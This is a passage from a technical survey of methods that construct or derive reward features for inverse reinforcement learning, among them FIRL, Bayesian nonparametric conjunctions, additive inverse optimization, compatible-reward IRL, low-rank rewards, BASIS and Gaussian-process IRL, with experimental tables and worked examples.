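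| Method | Wrong actions | Distance from the expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.41 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.31 |
| Boosted margin, starting from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.41 |
| Boosted margin, starting from all features | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.07 |
| Margin | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.07 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.05 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.05 |

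For the outlaw, FIRL chose the wrong action 24.2% of the time, and its average speed was 2.376, compared with 2.375 for the expert.

FIRL is only slightly better than the margin methods at predicting individual actions, but those methods mostly drive very slowly, and FIRL does not. The researchers gave the version in the third row a feature they knew to be relevant. It matched the expert's average speed exactly but had not learned when to drive fast. The researchers saw it sometimes speed in the right-hand lane, and the corresponding outlaw policy often sped past police.

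Levine and his coauthors attribute boosting's failure to the large number of irrelevant features. They suggest another reason is that boosting compares only two paths, whereas FIRL's first step considers every state. This is plausible, though they present it as an intuition. The test also suits FIRL very well, because simple combinations of the components describe both experts' rules.

A constructed feature should also carry over to other environments. Levine and colleagues claim that it can wherever its components "are well defined", since "fast ∧ police" means the same on any road. Their videos show the learned policies on a stretch of highway not used for training. This is a mild test, because the new stretch has the same kinds of lanes and vehicles, but a reward tied to particular places on the first stretch would have failed it.

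### Leaving the number of conjunctions open

FIRL requires every demonstrated action to be optimal, so a single mistake by the expert can cause the tree to add a feature that makes the mistake look optimal. In their 2011 paper on Gaussian processes, Levine and colleagues themselves criticise earlier feature-construction methods for assuming an optimal expert.

The tree also needs many leaves to represent independent preferences, because it puts every state in exactly one leaf. If a driver dislikes speeding near police and, independently, dislikes changing lanes in the rain, two conjunctions with a weight each can represent both preferences. A tree has to repeat the second rule inside each of the first rule's three leaves, which takes nine leaves in total, and three such rules take 27.

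Choi and Kim (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address both problems. They let several conjunctions apply to the same state and infer the conjunctions, their number and their weights from the behaviour. Like any Bayesian method, theirs needs a prior, which gives the plausibility of each set of conjunctions before any behaviour is observed, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the observed behaviour under a given reward.

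The prior is the Indian buffet process, named after a story in which diners choose dishes from an endless buffet. Here the diners are components and the dishes are conjunctions. The first component joins a random number of conjunctions, α on average. The second joins each of those with probability ½, then starts a random number of new ones, α/2 on average. In general, the i-th component joins each existing conjunction with probability n/i, where n is the number of earlier components in that conjunction, and starts an average of α/i new ones.

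The process sets no limit on the number of conjunctions but favours a small number. With α = 1 and 31 components, the expected number is α(1 + ½ + … + 1/31), or about four. The method is non-parametric in that the estimate can grow if the behaviour requires more. Choi and Kim add a coin flip that determines whether each component appears negated, and an on/off switch for each component that lets the method ignore irrelevant ones.

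The likelihood comes from a model in which the agent in state s chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(ηQ*(s, a)). Q* is the total discounted reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and η measures how reliably the agent picks the best action. An action that is suboptimal under a given reward makes that reward less probable but does not rule it out.

No formula gives the most plausible conjunctions directly, so Choi and Kim use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method of sampling by small random changes. Starting from some set of conjunctions and weights, the algorithm goes through these operations again and again:

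1. Turn each component's switch on or off.
2. Decide whether each component appears negated in each conjunction.
3. Add components to existing conjunctions or remove them, and propose new conjunctions.
4. Change each weight slightly.

The algorithm makes each change at random, favouring rewards that explain the behaviour well and have a high prior probability. In the long run, it visits each possible reward in proportion to how plausible that reward is given the data. This takes a lot of computation. With 31 components and four conjunctions, one pass considers about 300 changes, and each one that alters the reward requires solving for the optimal behaviour again.

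### Four conjunctions instead of 21

Choi and Kim first tested the method on a 32 by 32 grid of cells with coloured objects scattered across it. Each component had the form "the nearest object of colour c is less than j steps away", for every colour and every j from 1 to 32. The true reward was 1 for cells less than 3 steps from an object of colour 1 and less than 2 steps from one of colour 2, −2 for cells that met only the first condition, and 0 elsewhere. They measured how much value the learned policy lost under the true reward, both on the training grids and on new grids with the objects placed differently.

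With an optimal expert, the method did better than FIRL and about as well as the Gaussian-process method. When the expert sometimes took random actions, it did better than both, which Choi and Kim put down to the likelihood. FIRL needed 21 features where their method found four:

| Weight | Conjunction |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | closer than 3 to colour 1 ∧ closer than 2 to colour 2 |
| −11.53 | closer than 3 to colour 1 ∧ not closer than 2 to colour 2 |
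| −7.29 | the same two conditions ∧ closer than 9 to colour 3 |
| 0.51 | not closer than 9 to colour 3 |

The first two conjunctions are the ones in the true reward. The other two are spurious, since colour 3 doesn't matter. If we scale the rewards so that a good cell is worth 1 more than an ordinary one, a bad cell is worth −1.3 when colour 3 is far away and −2.2 when it is near, instead of −2 in both cases. A reader who knew the grid could notice colour 3 in the list and question why it was there.

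On a simulated highway, the expert drove as fast as possible but avoided the two highest speeds within a distance of 2 of a police vehicle. The new method again beat FIRL and did slightly worse than the Gaussian process. FIRL's inferred reward looked very different from the true one, which is odd given its success with the outlaw. Choi and Kim used the code that Levine's group had released, so a faulty re-implementation is unlikely to be the cause. Their expert's actions failed 30% of the time, and they recorded only 200 steps. FIRL may perform poorly with so little data.

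These experiments show that a non-parametric reward can be readable. Choi and Kim's reward grows by adding named pieces, so it produces a list of rules that someone could check. The Gaussian-process method is also non-parametric and performed about as well, but it doesn't produce such a list.

### What the taxi drivers avoided

For a test with real people, Choi and Kim used 500 trips by 10 San Francisco taxis on a network of 20,531 road segments. The components described the road type, speed limit, number of lanes, whether the road was one-way, and the turn angle. They required all weights to be negative, so every feature is something drivers avoid to some degree.

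| Method | Correct turns | Correct share of route |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06% | 32.91% |
| Weights set from how often each component occurs | 83.79% | 43.42% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, components only | 80.27% | 42.80% |
| Bayesian IRL, components only | 84.97% | 46.87% |
| Conjunctions, single most plausible set | 86.22% | 48.42% |
| Conjunctions, average over all samples | 86.28% | 48.70% |

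The fairest comparison is between Bayesian IRL and the single most plausible set, because both use the same model of how drivers choose. Conjunctions improve the predictions by about 1.3 percentage points for turns and 1.6 for routes. The standard error of the Bayesian route score alone is 0.92 points, so the improvement for routes could be due to chance.

The last row averages the rewards of many samples, each with its own conjunctions, so it can't be read as one short list. To get a readable list, Choi and Kim use the single most plausible set of conjunctions, which here predicts almost as well as the average.

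That set has nine features. The heaviest penalty, −2.40, is for a hard left turn, which often means crossing oncoming traffic. The second heaviest, −1.98, has five conditions: highway, not a secondary street, limit not below 20 mph, not a soft right turn and not straight on. Choi and Kim sensibly interpret it as a penalty for turning on a highway, except to take an exit ramp. The condition about secondary streets is redundant because the first condition already requires a highway.

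They also conclude that drivers prefer primary streets, with a weight of −0.11, to highways, with −0.27. This is less secure, because each conjunction is easy to read by itself, but several usually apply at once and their weights have to be added. Another conjunction gives −0.41 to any road that is neither a highway nor one-way. Driving straight along a two-lane, two-way primary street with a limit of 30 to 40 mph therefore has a total weight of −0.52, while the same on a highway has −0.27. Highways become worse only when the limit is above 40 mph, which adds −1.38. Most highways have such a limit, so the conclusion probably holds, but the two weights they cite don't establish it.

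### The choice moves down to the components

With both methods, someone who lists "speeding" and "police near" as components doesn't also have to guess that they interact. If every full combination of yes/no components has its own conjunction, a weighted sum of the conjunctions can assign each combination any reward, so it can represent every objective that depends only on the components. An unnecessary component also does less harm than in a plain weighted sum, because the method can leave it out. It doesn't always do so, as colour 3 shows.

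A missing component is as harmful as before. Choi and Kim assume that a domain expert supplies every indicator that might influence the reward, and call this "a small assumption". It is small for coloured objects on a grid but large for taxi drivers. The components they list include no distance, travel time or traffic, so a road segment gets the same reward whether it is 50 metres or a mile long, and no conjunction of road type and speed limit can correct that.

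Listing more components doesn't fully solve the problem either. If the list contains a threshold for every row and column of a map, conjunctions of them can pick out each individual cell. The method can then reproduce any reward on that map, which brings back all the ambiguity of giving each state its own reward. The resulting features would also be useless on another map because they rely on grid coordinates, whereas distance to the nearest police car would carry over. Whoever picks the components therefore largely determines what the method can generalise.

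Yes/no components also require choosing where to put the thresholds. Choi and Kim avoided this choice on the grid by listing every distance. On the road they had to divide speed limits into four bands, and a change in a driver's preferences at 35 mph would have fallen in the middle of one.

Building features out of simpler components makes the choice of features much less arbitrary when people can name the relevant facts but can't say how they combine, as with traffic rules. It helps little when people have trouble noticing the relevant facts.

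### What became of the idea

Neither algorithm became a standard tool. In 2018, Arora and Doshi still called FIRL a "unique effort" to learn feature functions. Part of the reason is that FIRL needs discrete states and hand-engineered components and does not suit continuous state spaces, as *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) notes. By 2022, researchers had mostly gone back to specifying features by hand or turned to neural networks.

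Baimukashev and colleagues discuss both methods as earlier attempts at the problem they address with polynomial selection. Their own method starts from the state variables, so it does not require relevant components. This again shifts the choice to a lower level, where someone must decide which variables describe the state.

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) also builds a tree, but from a person's comparisons of pairs of trajectories instead of demonstrations. The algorithm uses these comparisons to estimate a score for each trajectory, then grows a tree with a reward at each leaf. To choose each split, it tries every state and action variable, with every value that occurs in the recorded trajectories as a possible threshold, so the analyst no longer sets the thresholds. It then undoes the splits one at a time and keeps the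 tree that best balances agreement with the comparisons against size.

*Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025) introduced a way to grow a decision tree without a fixed list of components. Each time the algorithm splits a leaf, it prompts a language model to propose new features, written as short programs. The method learns to predict labels from examples and does not model an agent or a reward. It would be natural to try it in FIRL's second step, which is also an ordinary prediction problem, with the current reward as the quantity to predict.

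## Deriving the basis from the behaviour itself

FIRL and the Bayesian method of Choi and Kim build conjunctions automatically, but somebody still has to list the components. Other researchers have tried to calculate the terms of the objective without such a list. Behaviour alone can't determine the objective, because many different rewards explain it equally well, so these researchers replace the list with assumptions about the mathematical form of the objective, how the agent chooses its actions, or other tasks in the same environment.

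### One unknown function for each variable

Suppose a person presses on a plate with two fingers to produce a required total force, and always divides the force equally between them. If x₁ and x₂ are the two forces, minimising x₁² + x₂² predicts equal shares, and so does minimising x₁³ + x₂³. Data from this task therefore cannot show which objective she minimises, but the two objectives give different predictions for other tasks. On a lever where the force of finger 2 counts double, the squared objective predicts that finger 2 presses twice as hard as finger 1, while the cubed objective predicts 1.41 times as hard.

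Terekhov and Zatsiorsky (2011), in *Analytical and numerical analysis of inverse optimization problems*, use a four-finger version of this puzzle to ask when behaviour does determine the cost. They assume that the cost is a sum of smooth functions of one variable each,

J(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n),

and that the task fixes k weighted sums of the variables, written Cx = b. The functions can have any smooth shape. A theorem that they had proved with colleagues in 2010 gives four conditions under which the data determine them:

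1. The cost really is a sum of functions of single variables.
2. The experimenters vary all the entries of b independently, so that the observed optima fill a k-dimensional surface.
3. There are at least two constraints.
4. The constraints don't split the variables into groups that have no bearing on each other.

If all four hold, any two nonlinear costs J₁ and J₂ that explain the data satisfy

J₁(x) = r J₂(x) + qᵀCx + constant.

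Three fingers are enough to show why this works. Suppose the task fixes the total force, x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and the turning force about the middle finger, x₁ − x₃. The person can then vary her forces in only one way, by adding a little to both outer fingers and taking twice as much from the middle one. At the optimum, this makes no difference to the cost:

f₁′(x₁) + f₃′(x₃) = 2f₂′(x₂).

Here f′ is the marginal cost, the extra cost of pressing slightly harder. The experimenters vary the total force and the turning force independently, which gives them many pairs of outer forces that occur with the same middle force. Between any two of these pairs, finger 1's marginal cost must rise by exactly as much as finger 3's falls. Enough of these comparisons determine the shape of each curve.

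If the task fixes only the total, the condition for an optimum is f₁′(x₁) = f₂′(x₂) = f₃′(x₃). If all three derivatives are positive, squaring them leaves them equal, so an objective with quite different curves has the same optima. This is also why the two-finger task couldn't distinguish squares from cubes.

Three things remain undetermined. The factor r only changes the units, and the constant affects no choice, but the term qᵀCx matters more. It could, for example, add 5 to the objective for every newton of total force, and nobody could detect this in a task that fixes the total. Terekhov and Zatsiorsky add a few observations from a task with different constraints to find this term.

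They tested the theorem on an invented cost whose three terms were e^(x₁/2), (1 − x₂)² and x₃⁴/(1 + x₃²). They calculated the optimum for 121 combinations of the two constraints, then fitted the three functions twice, once with polynomials up to the fourth order and once with exponentials. The two fitted formulas look nothing like each other or the true cost. The polynomial one contains x₂³ and x₂⁴, although the true cost is only quadratic in x₂. Within the range of the data, both sets of graphs almost coincide with the true ones, and the predicted forces are off by an average of about 1% of the data's standard deviation, but outside that range the graphs diverge.

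The basis functions in this method only serve to draw a curve, and their coefficients don't show what the person cares about. The graph for each finger can be interpreted, because it shows how quickly the cost rises as the finger presses harder. Terekhov and Zatsiorsky also see no reason for the nervous system to prefer cost functions with simple formulas. They suspect that researchers favour such formulas partly because the preference hides the ambiguity.

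Breaking the conditions can produce a convincing wrong answer. With the total force as the only constraint, the researchers built a modified cost that looked quite different from the original but had nearly the same optima. When they gave data from the modified cost to a nested search, it returned a close match to the original. Their own method minimises a residual like the one in the tent example. It broke down in this case because its equations had no unique solution, and that visible failure is much more useful than a plausible wrong answer.

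The assumption that the cost is additive replaces the hand-made list of basis functions. It allows even a product such as x₁²x₂²x₃², because the product's logarithm is a sum and has the same minimum. The assumption can also be refuted. When researchers applied the method to a task in which people produce a force in a given direction, no additive cost could explain the behaviour.

But the researcher has to choose the variables in which the cost is additive. For example, (x₁ + x₂)² is not a sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂, but it is a function of the single variable x₁ + x₂. Martin, Terekhov and colleagues faced this choice in *Optimization and variability of motor behavior in multifinger tasks*, when they asked whether people optimise individual finger forces or the commands the brain sends to the fingers. The theorem also requires linear constraints, which suits pressing and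 gripping but not the arm movements discussed earlier.

### Rewards that leave the expert nothing to improve

Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the expert's policy instead of the form of the reward. If a policy πθ with adjustable parameters θ is the best of its kind, no small change in θ improves the expected return. The gradient of the return must therefore be zero:

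Σ d(s, a) ∇log πθ(a|s) Q(s, a) = 0,

where the sum runs over states s and actions a. The factor d(s, a) measures how often the expert takes action a in state s, ∇log πθ(a|s) shows how a small change in θ would alter the probability of that action, and Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that follows it.

The analyst can estimate everything except Q from the demonstrations, by fitting a policy model to the expert's actions and counting visits. This leaves one linear equation in Q for each policy parameter. Any weighted sum of solutions is also a solution, so the solutions form a subspace, and singular value decomposition gives a basis for it.

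These basis functions describe Q, not the reward. To turn them into reward features, Metelli and colleagues subtract the policy's average Q in state s from each Q(s, a). The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better an action is than what the expert usually does in that state. Using the advantage as the reward leaves optimal behaviour unchanged and doesn't require a model of the environment.

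Suppose a driver uses the left, middle and right lanes equally often, and only immediate rewards matter. The analyst's policy model has a single parameter θ, the driver's tendency to favour the right, which makes the three probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), 1 and e^θ. Equal use of the lanes means that θ is zero. Increasing θ slightly would move probability from the left lane to the right and leave the middle lane almost unaffected, so the gradient of expected reward is zero only if the outer lanes have equal rewards. After subtracting the average, the rewards that satisfy this condition are the multiples of (1, −2, 1).

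Half of these multiples are wrong because they make the outer lanes better than the middle one, so θ = 0 gives the lowest return instead of the highest. The method has to check second derivatives, and in this case it flips the sign and outputs (−1, 2, −1), a preference for the middle lane.

But the driver may not care about lanes at all. If the analyst had added a parameter for the tendency to take the middle lane, the gradient condition would have made all three lanes equally good and the derived reward zero. More generally, if an expert takes every action with nonzero probability and the policy model can adjust every probability, the only Q functions left are those that assign the same value to all actions in a state, and subtracting the average reduces them to zero.

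The method therefore finds a reward only because the policy model is too simple to express every possible change in behaviour. That model takes the place of the hand-made list. Metelli and colleagues recognise part of this trade-off, as they expect a complex policy model to overfit and a simple one to generalise better.

In realistic problems many compatible features remain, and the method has to combine them into one reward. It favours the reward whose return would fall most steeply if the expert's parameters changed, much as Ng and Russell favoured a wide gap between the expert's action and the next best. An exact search is too slow, so the researchers use a shortcut:

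1. Calculate the matrix of second derivatives of the return (the Hessian) for each reward feature.
2. Discard features for which the return rises in some directions and falls in others.
3. Flip the sign of features for which the expert's policy is a minimum.
4. Weight each remaining feature in proportion to its total curvature, the trace of its Hessian.

The second step may throw away features that the best reward needs, as the researchers acknowledge.

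They trained new policies on the derived reward in three simulated problems and compared them with policies trained on the true reward and with other methods. In Taxi, the agent has to fetch a passenger and drive to a destination. With 100 demonstrations, policies trained on the derived reward reached good performance faster than those trained on the true reward, even when the expert sometimes acted at random. Copying the actions of such an expert worked badly, and maximum-entropy IRL learned slowly even with the derived features.

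The linear-quadratic problem requires keeping a single number near zero without large corrections. With 20 demonstrations, the method derived a reward that brought the learner closer to the expert's parameter, in fewer steps, than the true reward or an earlier gradient method with hand-chosen features. One of those hand-chosen sets consisted of the squares of the state and the action, the natural choice for such a problem. In Car on the Hill, with 20 demonstrations from an expert that took 10% of its actions at random, the derived reward also led to faster learning than the true reward and to a better policy than copying the expert.

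Metelli and colleagues call it unexpected that a derived reward can outperform the true one. The likely reason is that an advantage gives the learner immediate feedback on each action, whereas the reward for delivering a passenger comes at the end of the trip. The experiments measure how fast a policy improves, so they are good evidence that the derived reward is an efficient training signal, but they don't measure how closely it resembles what the expert wanted. An advantage also depends on how the environment behaves, so it can mislead when the environment changes.

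A person would learn little from reading the derived features. Each is a column of numbers, with one number for every state and action the expert visited. For anything the expert never did, the method can only fill in an arbitrary penalty.

Human experts would rarely meet the zero-gradient condition exactly, even under their own true reward. In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati and Mutti (2025) treat compatibility as a matter of degree. A reward is more compatible with the demonstrations the closer the expert's performance under it is to optimal. This is more realistic, but it only grades rewards and doesn't supply the terms needed to build them.

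### Few features, many moments

Someone exploring a town may want to look around, then find water, then go home. If the reward changes in this way, the changes carry information about its terms. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, assume that the reward at every moment is a weighted sum of the same few unknown features and that only the weights change. The number of features is also unknown.

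They write the reward at time t as a column r_t with one entry for each state and action, and put the columns side by side:

[r₀ r₁ … r_{T−1}] = UW.

Each column of U is a feature, and each column of W holds the weights at one moment. With K features, the reward matrix has rank at most K, meaning that at most K of its columns are linearly independent. Searching for U and W directly is hard, so Shehab and colleagues instead look for the lowest-rank reward matrix that explains the behaviour.

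For a maximum-entropy agent, the rewards that explain a policy π have a simple form:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and ν can be any function of state and time, apart from being zero at the end. The choice of ν is the ambiguity described in the first section, and the method resolves it by choosing the ν that gives the lowest rank. Minimising rank exactly is still too hard, so the researchers minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This tends to make small singular values exactly zero, as an L1 penalty does with small weights.

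The assumption only helps if the reward changes. A constant reward gives a matrix of identical columns, which has rank one, so the method recovers a single "feature" that is the whole reward. The assumption also favours simpler explanations, so the method may recover only two motives for an agent that has four, if two can explain its behaviour.

### The same rewards under different names

Even a perfectly recovered matrix doesn't determine its features. For any invertible K × K matrix M,

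UW = (UM)(M⁻¹W).

The features UM are mixtures of the old ones, and the weights M⁻¹W exactly undo the mixing. For example, one feature might equal 1 at home and another 1 at the water, with these weights at three moments. The last two columns describe the same rewards with different features, "either place", which equals 1 at both places, and "home over water", which equals 1 at home and −1 at the water.

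| Moment | Home | Water | Either place | Home over water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| Late | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Early on, for example, being at home earns 3 in the original basis and 2 + 1 in the other. An analyst using the original features would describe two separate wants that rise and fall, while one using the other features would describe a constant liking for both places and a changing preference between them. Both accounts make the same predictions for every possible environment, so no further observation of this agent can decide between them. These two bases are also unusually readable, since most choices of M give mixtures such as 0.7 of home minus 1.9 of water.

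The behaviour can therefore identify the span of the features, but not the individual features. Terekhov and Zatsiorsky avoid this problem by assuming from the start that each function belongs to one finger, which also gives the function a name. A comparable assumption here might be that each feature concerns as few places as possible, which would select "home" and "water". This would work poorly for an agent that avoids walls, because that preference concerns many places.

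### The home-and-water experiment

Shehab and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 cells with a home in one corner and water at the bottom. Wind sometimes blew the agent off course. The true reward had two features, "at home" and "at the water", with weights that drifted randomly over 50 time steps. The reward matrix had 125 rows and 50 columns, but its true rank was two because there were only two features.

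The recovered features look almost exactly like the true ones, and cleaner than those from dynamic IRL, an earlier method by Ashwood, Jha and Pillow. But the factorisation isn't unique, so the researchers aligned the computed basis with the true features before comparing them. This is a fair way to check that the method found the right span. It does not show that anyone would have recognised home and water in the raw output, and with real data there are no true features to align with.

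A transfer test gives better evidence, because it uses only the complete reward, which doesn't depend on the choice of M. The researchers computed the best policy for each inferred reward in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with cells that are hard to leave. The table gives the log-likelihood, under each policy, of the behaviour of an agent with the true reward. Values closer to zero are better.

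| Policy | Grid with barriers | Grid with sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Optimal for the low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Optimal for the dynamic IRL reward | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Optimal for a maximum-entropy reward with constant weights | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
| Old policy, unchanged | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |

The low-rank reward comes close to the true one in both grids. With barriers, the two competing rewards do worse than ignoring the change and keeping the old policy. The researchers gave the constant-weights method the true features, but the comparison with it isn't very informative because no constant reward can represent changing wants.

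For this test, all the methods received the agent's exact action probabilities at every moment. With real data, the analyst has to estimate those probabilities separately for each cell and time step from a limited number of trajectories. Shehab and colleagues ran a related experiment on the same grid, in which the reward switched abruptly five times. Their method found all five switches with 8 million trajectories, but only about one with 200,000. No study of human movement has close to either number.

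### Features from earlier tasks

People need far less data than learning algorithms do to guess what someone wants. If a person walks towards a wall, an observer will suppose that she is going to the light switch rather than to an arbitrary spot, because the observer knows what people usually want in a room. In *Basis for Intentions*, Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) try to give a learning algorithm similar experience. Their method, BASIS, first trains on several tasks with known rewards and learns features that can express all of those rewards. It then uses these features to infer an unknown objective from demonstrations.

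The method relies on successor features, which separate what will happen from how much it is worth. If the reward is again a weighted sum of features, φ·w, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a)·w,

where ψ(s, a) holds the successor features. These are the feature expectations from Abbeel and Ng's method, but for an agent that starts by taking action a in state s. If the goal changes, the agent can re-evaluate its current policy by changing w alone. The best policy may change as well, however, and then ψ also needs updating.

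During practice, neural networks learn one φ for all tasks and a separate w for each, so that φ·w matches the known rewards. They learn ψ at the same time. Given demonstrations of a new task, the algorithm keeps φ fixed and sets w to the average of the weights learned in practice. It then adjusts w and ψ to make the demonstrated actions probable under a maximum-entropy policy, while keeping ψ consistent with φ.

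In the simplest test, an agent gathered red, orange and green fruit on a grid. It practised three tasks, each rewarding one colour. The demonstrator then collected 80% red and 20% orange fruit, a mixture the agent had never practised. BASIS predicted the demonstrator's reward better after 100 demonstrations than the competing methods did after 1,000. But even after 10,000 demonstrations, its learned policy earned 15 less than the demonstrator's 40.

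In simulated highway driving, the ten practice tasks rewarded keeping to a target speed, a distance from the car ahead and a preferred lane, and avoiding collisions. After just one demonstration of a new combination of these rewards, BASIS predicted the reward better than its competitors. It kept to the demonstrator's preferred left lane 80% of the time, compared with 60% for IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method. In all three test environments, the third of which was a roundabout, it surpassed its competitors' final performance with less than a third of the demonstrations.

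Only part of this comes from the learned basis. When Abdulhai and colleagues removed the practice phase but kept the successor features, the algorithm still matched or beat the competing methods on fruit picking and the highway. It did badly only on the roundabout, the most complex environment. All the variants did worse than the full method, so practice helps, but comparing the full method only with competing methods overstates the importance of practice in the simpler tests.

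Practice tasks replace the list of features, but somebody has to design them, which the researchers name as the method's main limitation. Every practice reward on the highway combined speed, distance, lane and collisions, so the designers had in effect written a short list of what drivers care about, with the usual risk of leaving something out.

Designing tasks can still be easier than naming features, particularly when the input is an image. For example, a designer can reward picking red fruit without defining redness in pixels. The practice also takes place in a simulator, which is usually much cheaper than collecting human demonstrations.

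The individual features of BASIS are no easier to name than those of a low-rank factorisation, because one can again mix φ by any invertible matrix and adjust w to compensate. In the fruit task, φ has 64 entries, but three practice rewards can determine at most three independent combinations of them. The weight on entry 17 therefore means nothing by itself. The total φ·w doesn't change under such mixing, so a person can still compare the rewards the model predicts for a red fruit and a green one, but she has to think of comparing colours herself.

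## Gaussian-process rewards: no list of terms, but some account of what matters

A Gaussian process replaces the list of features with the assumption that similar situations earn similar rewards. The analyst still describes each situation by numbers, such as a car's speed and its distance from the nearest police car, but doesn't have to say whether the reward rises or falls with them or how they combine. Levine and colleagues built an IRL method, GPIRL, on this assumption in 2011, a year after FIRL.

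### Drawing a curve through two points

Suppose that a single number x describes each situation, and that an analyst knows the reward in two of them: 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. She wants to estimate it everywhere else. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over curves, under which the rewards at any collection of points have a joint normal distribution. Before she knows anything, the expected reward is 0 at every point. A function called the kernel gives the covariance of the rewards at two points, and a common choice is

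k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2).

With this kernel, the reward at each point has a standard deviation of 1. The rewards at two points have a correlation of 0.61 if the points are 1 apart and 0.01 if they are 3 apart.

Knowing some of the rewards rules out every curve that misses them. The average of the remaining curves is

r(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹u,

where u lists the known rewards, K holds the kernel values between the known points, and k(x) holds the kernel values between x and each known point. In the example, u is (0, 1) and K has the rows (1, 0.61) and (0.61, 1). K⁻¹u is then about (−0.96, 1.58), which gives

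r(x) = −0.96 exp(−x²/2) + 1.58 exp(−(x − 1)²/2).

At x = 0.5 both exponentials equal 0.88, so the estimated reward is 0.88 × (1.58 − 0.96), or about 0.55. The process also gives a standard deviation for each estimate.

| x | Estimated reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

By x = 5 the two known points have almost no influence, and the estimate is back to what the analyst assumed before she had any data.

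Each coefficient in this weighted sum of two bumps belongs to a place in the input space, and its size is whatever makes the overlapping bumps add up to the right totals, so the coefficients should not be read as the strengths of two aims. The coefficient at x = 0 is −0.96, although the reward there is 0. If the reward at x = 0 were 1, the coefficient at x = 1 would fall from 1.58 to 0.62, although the reward at x = 1 would be the same. Making the bumps ten times as wide would change the coefficients to −100 and 100.5, but would move the estimate at 0.5 only from 0.55 to 0.50.

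### Learning the rewards from actions

In IRL nobody observes the rewards. GPIRL therefore selects some situations as inducing points and treats the rewards there, u, as unknowns. For any guess at u, the formula r = KᵀK⁻¹u gives the reward in every state, where Kᵀ now has one row per state. The maximum-entropy model then gives the probability of each action, so the method can compare the guess with the demonstrations D. It searches for the u and the kernel parameters θ that maximise the joint log-likelihood

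log P(D | r) + log P(u, θ).

The term log P(D | r) measures how well the reward explains the behaviour, and log P(u, θ) measures how plausible the reward is under the Gaussian process:

log P(u, θ) = −½uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| + log P(θ) + constant.

The quantity uᵀK⁻¹u is large when rewards are far from zero or differ sharply between neighbouring points. With the two points above, for example, rewards of 1 and 1 are about seven times as probable as rewards of −1 and 1.

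Suppose an agent chooses ten times between standing at x = 0 and at x = 1, with no later consequences, and picks x = 1 nine times. Based on the choices alone, the best-fitting difference between the two rewards is ln 9, or about 2.2. With the kernel held fixed, the joint likelihood is highest at a difference of 1.13, which predicts x = 1 only 76% of the time. If the agent picked x = 1 in 90 of 100 choices, the difference would be 1.95 and the prediction 88%. The method therefore needs more evidence to infer a larger difference in reward. It also treats the single choice of x = 0 as noise, whereas FIRL would have to find a reward that makes that choice optimal.

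For situations with several inputs, Levine's group use the kernel

k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σᵢ λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

β sets the overall scale of the rewards, and each input has its own relevance weight λᵢ. If λᵢ is zero, two situations that differ only in input i must have the same reward. If it is large, even a small difference in that input allows a very different reward. GPIRL learns these weights from the behaviour, with a penalty that pushes them towards zero.

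Maximizing the joint likelihood can bring back the reward that is zero everywhere, because as β and u shrink to zero, −½ log|K| grows without limit while the probability of the demonstrations falls only to its value under random choice. Levine and colleagues add a prior on the kernel parameters to rule this out. The likelihood can also have several local maxima, so they restart the search from random values.

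### Coloured objects and police cars

The main test, objectworld, is a grid of coloured objects like the one Choi and Kim later used. Being near colour 1 is good or bad depending on whether colour 2 is also near. The inputs are distances to the nearest object of each colour, and the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time. On 32-by-32 grids, GPIRL needed only 16 demonstrations of eight steps each to learn rewards that performed as well as the true one. Linear maximum-entropy IRL and FIRL improved with more demonstrations but still performed worse than GPIRL.

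Each object has an inner and an outer colour, so 12 colours give 24 distances, only two of which matter. GPIRL still did well with 32 demonstrations, which is good evidence that it can ignore irrelevant inputs.

On a simulated highway, the expert again slowed down near police vehicles, this time within two car-lengths. With discrete inputs, GPIRL was modestly better than the other methods on the training roads and much better on new ones, which suggests that the other methods had fitted the same driving using the wrong inputs.

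Levine and colleagues also recorded a person driving in the simulator. Given 2 to 16 of these demonstrations, GPIRL learned the police rule more accurately than its competitors, and about as well as it had from artificial drivers. They conclude that the maximum-entropy model describes human mistakes reasonably well. But the researchers had specified the rule that the person was demonstrating, which is how they could measure the error. The experiment therefore shows that the method tolerates human mistakes, without showing that it can find out what a driver wants when nobody knows the answer.

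"Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes" says that its tasks were chosen to be hard for linear methods. It expects maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when good features are already known. GPIRL had a clear lead on the paper's own tasks, but not in Choi and Kim's later tests.

### Reading relevance weights and plots

The relevance weights are the closest thing in GPIRL to a readable list of what matters. On the highway, they could show that speed and the distance to police matter while the distance to motorcycles does not. Someone who expected fuel use to matter could also notice that its weight is zero.

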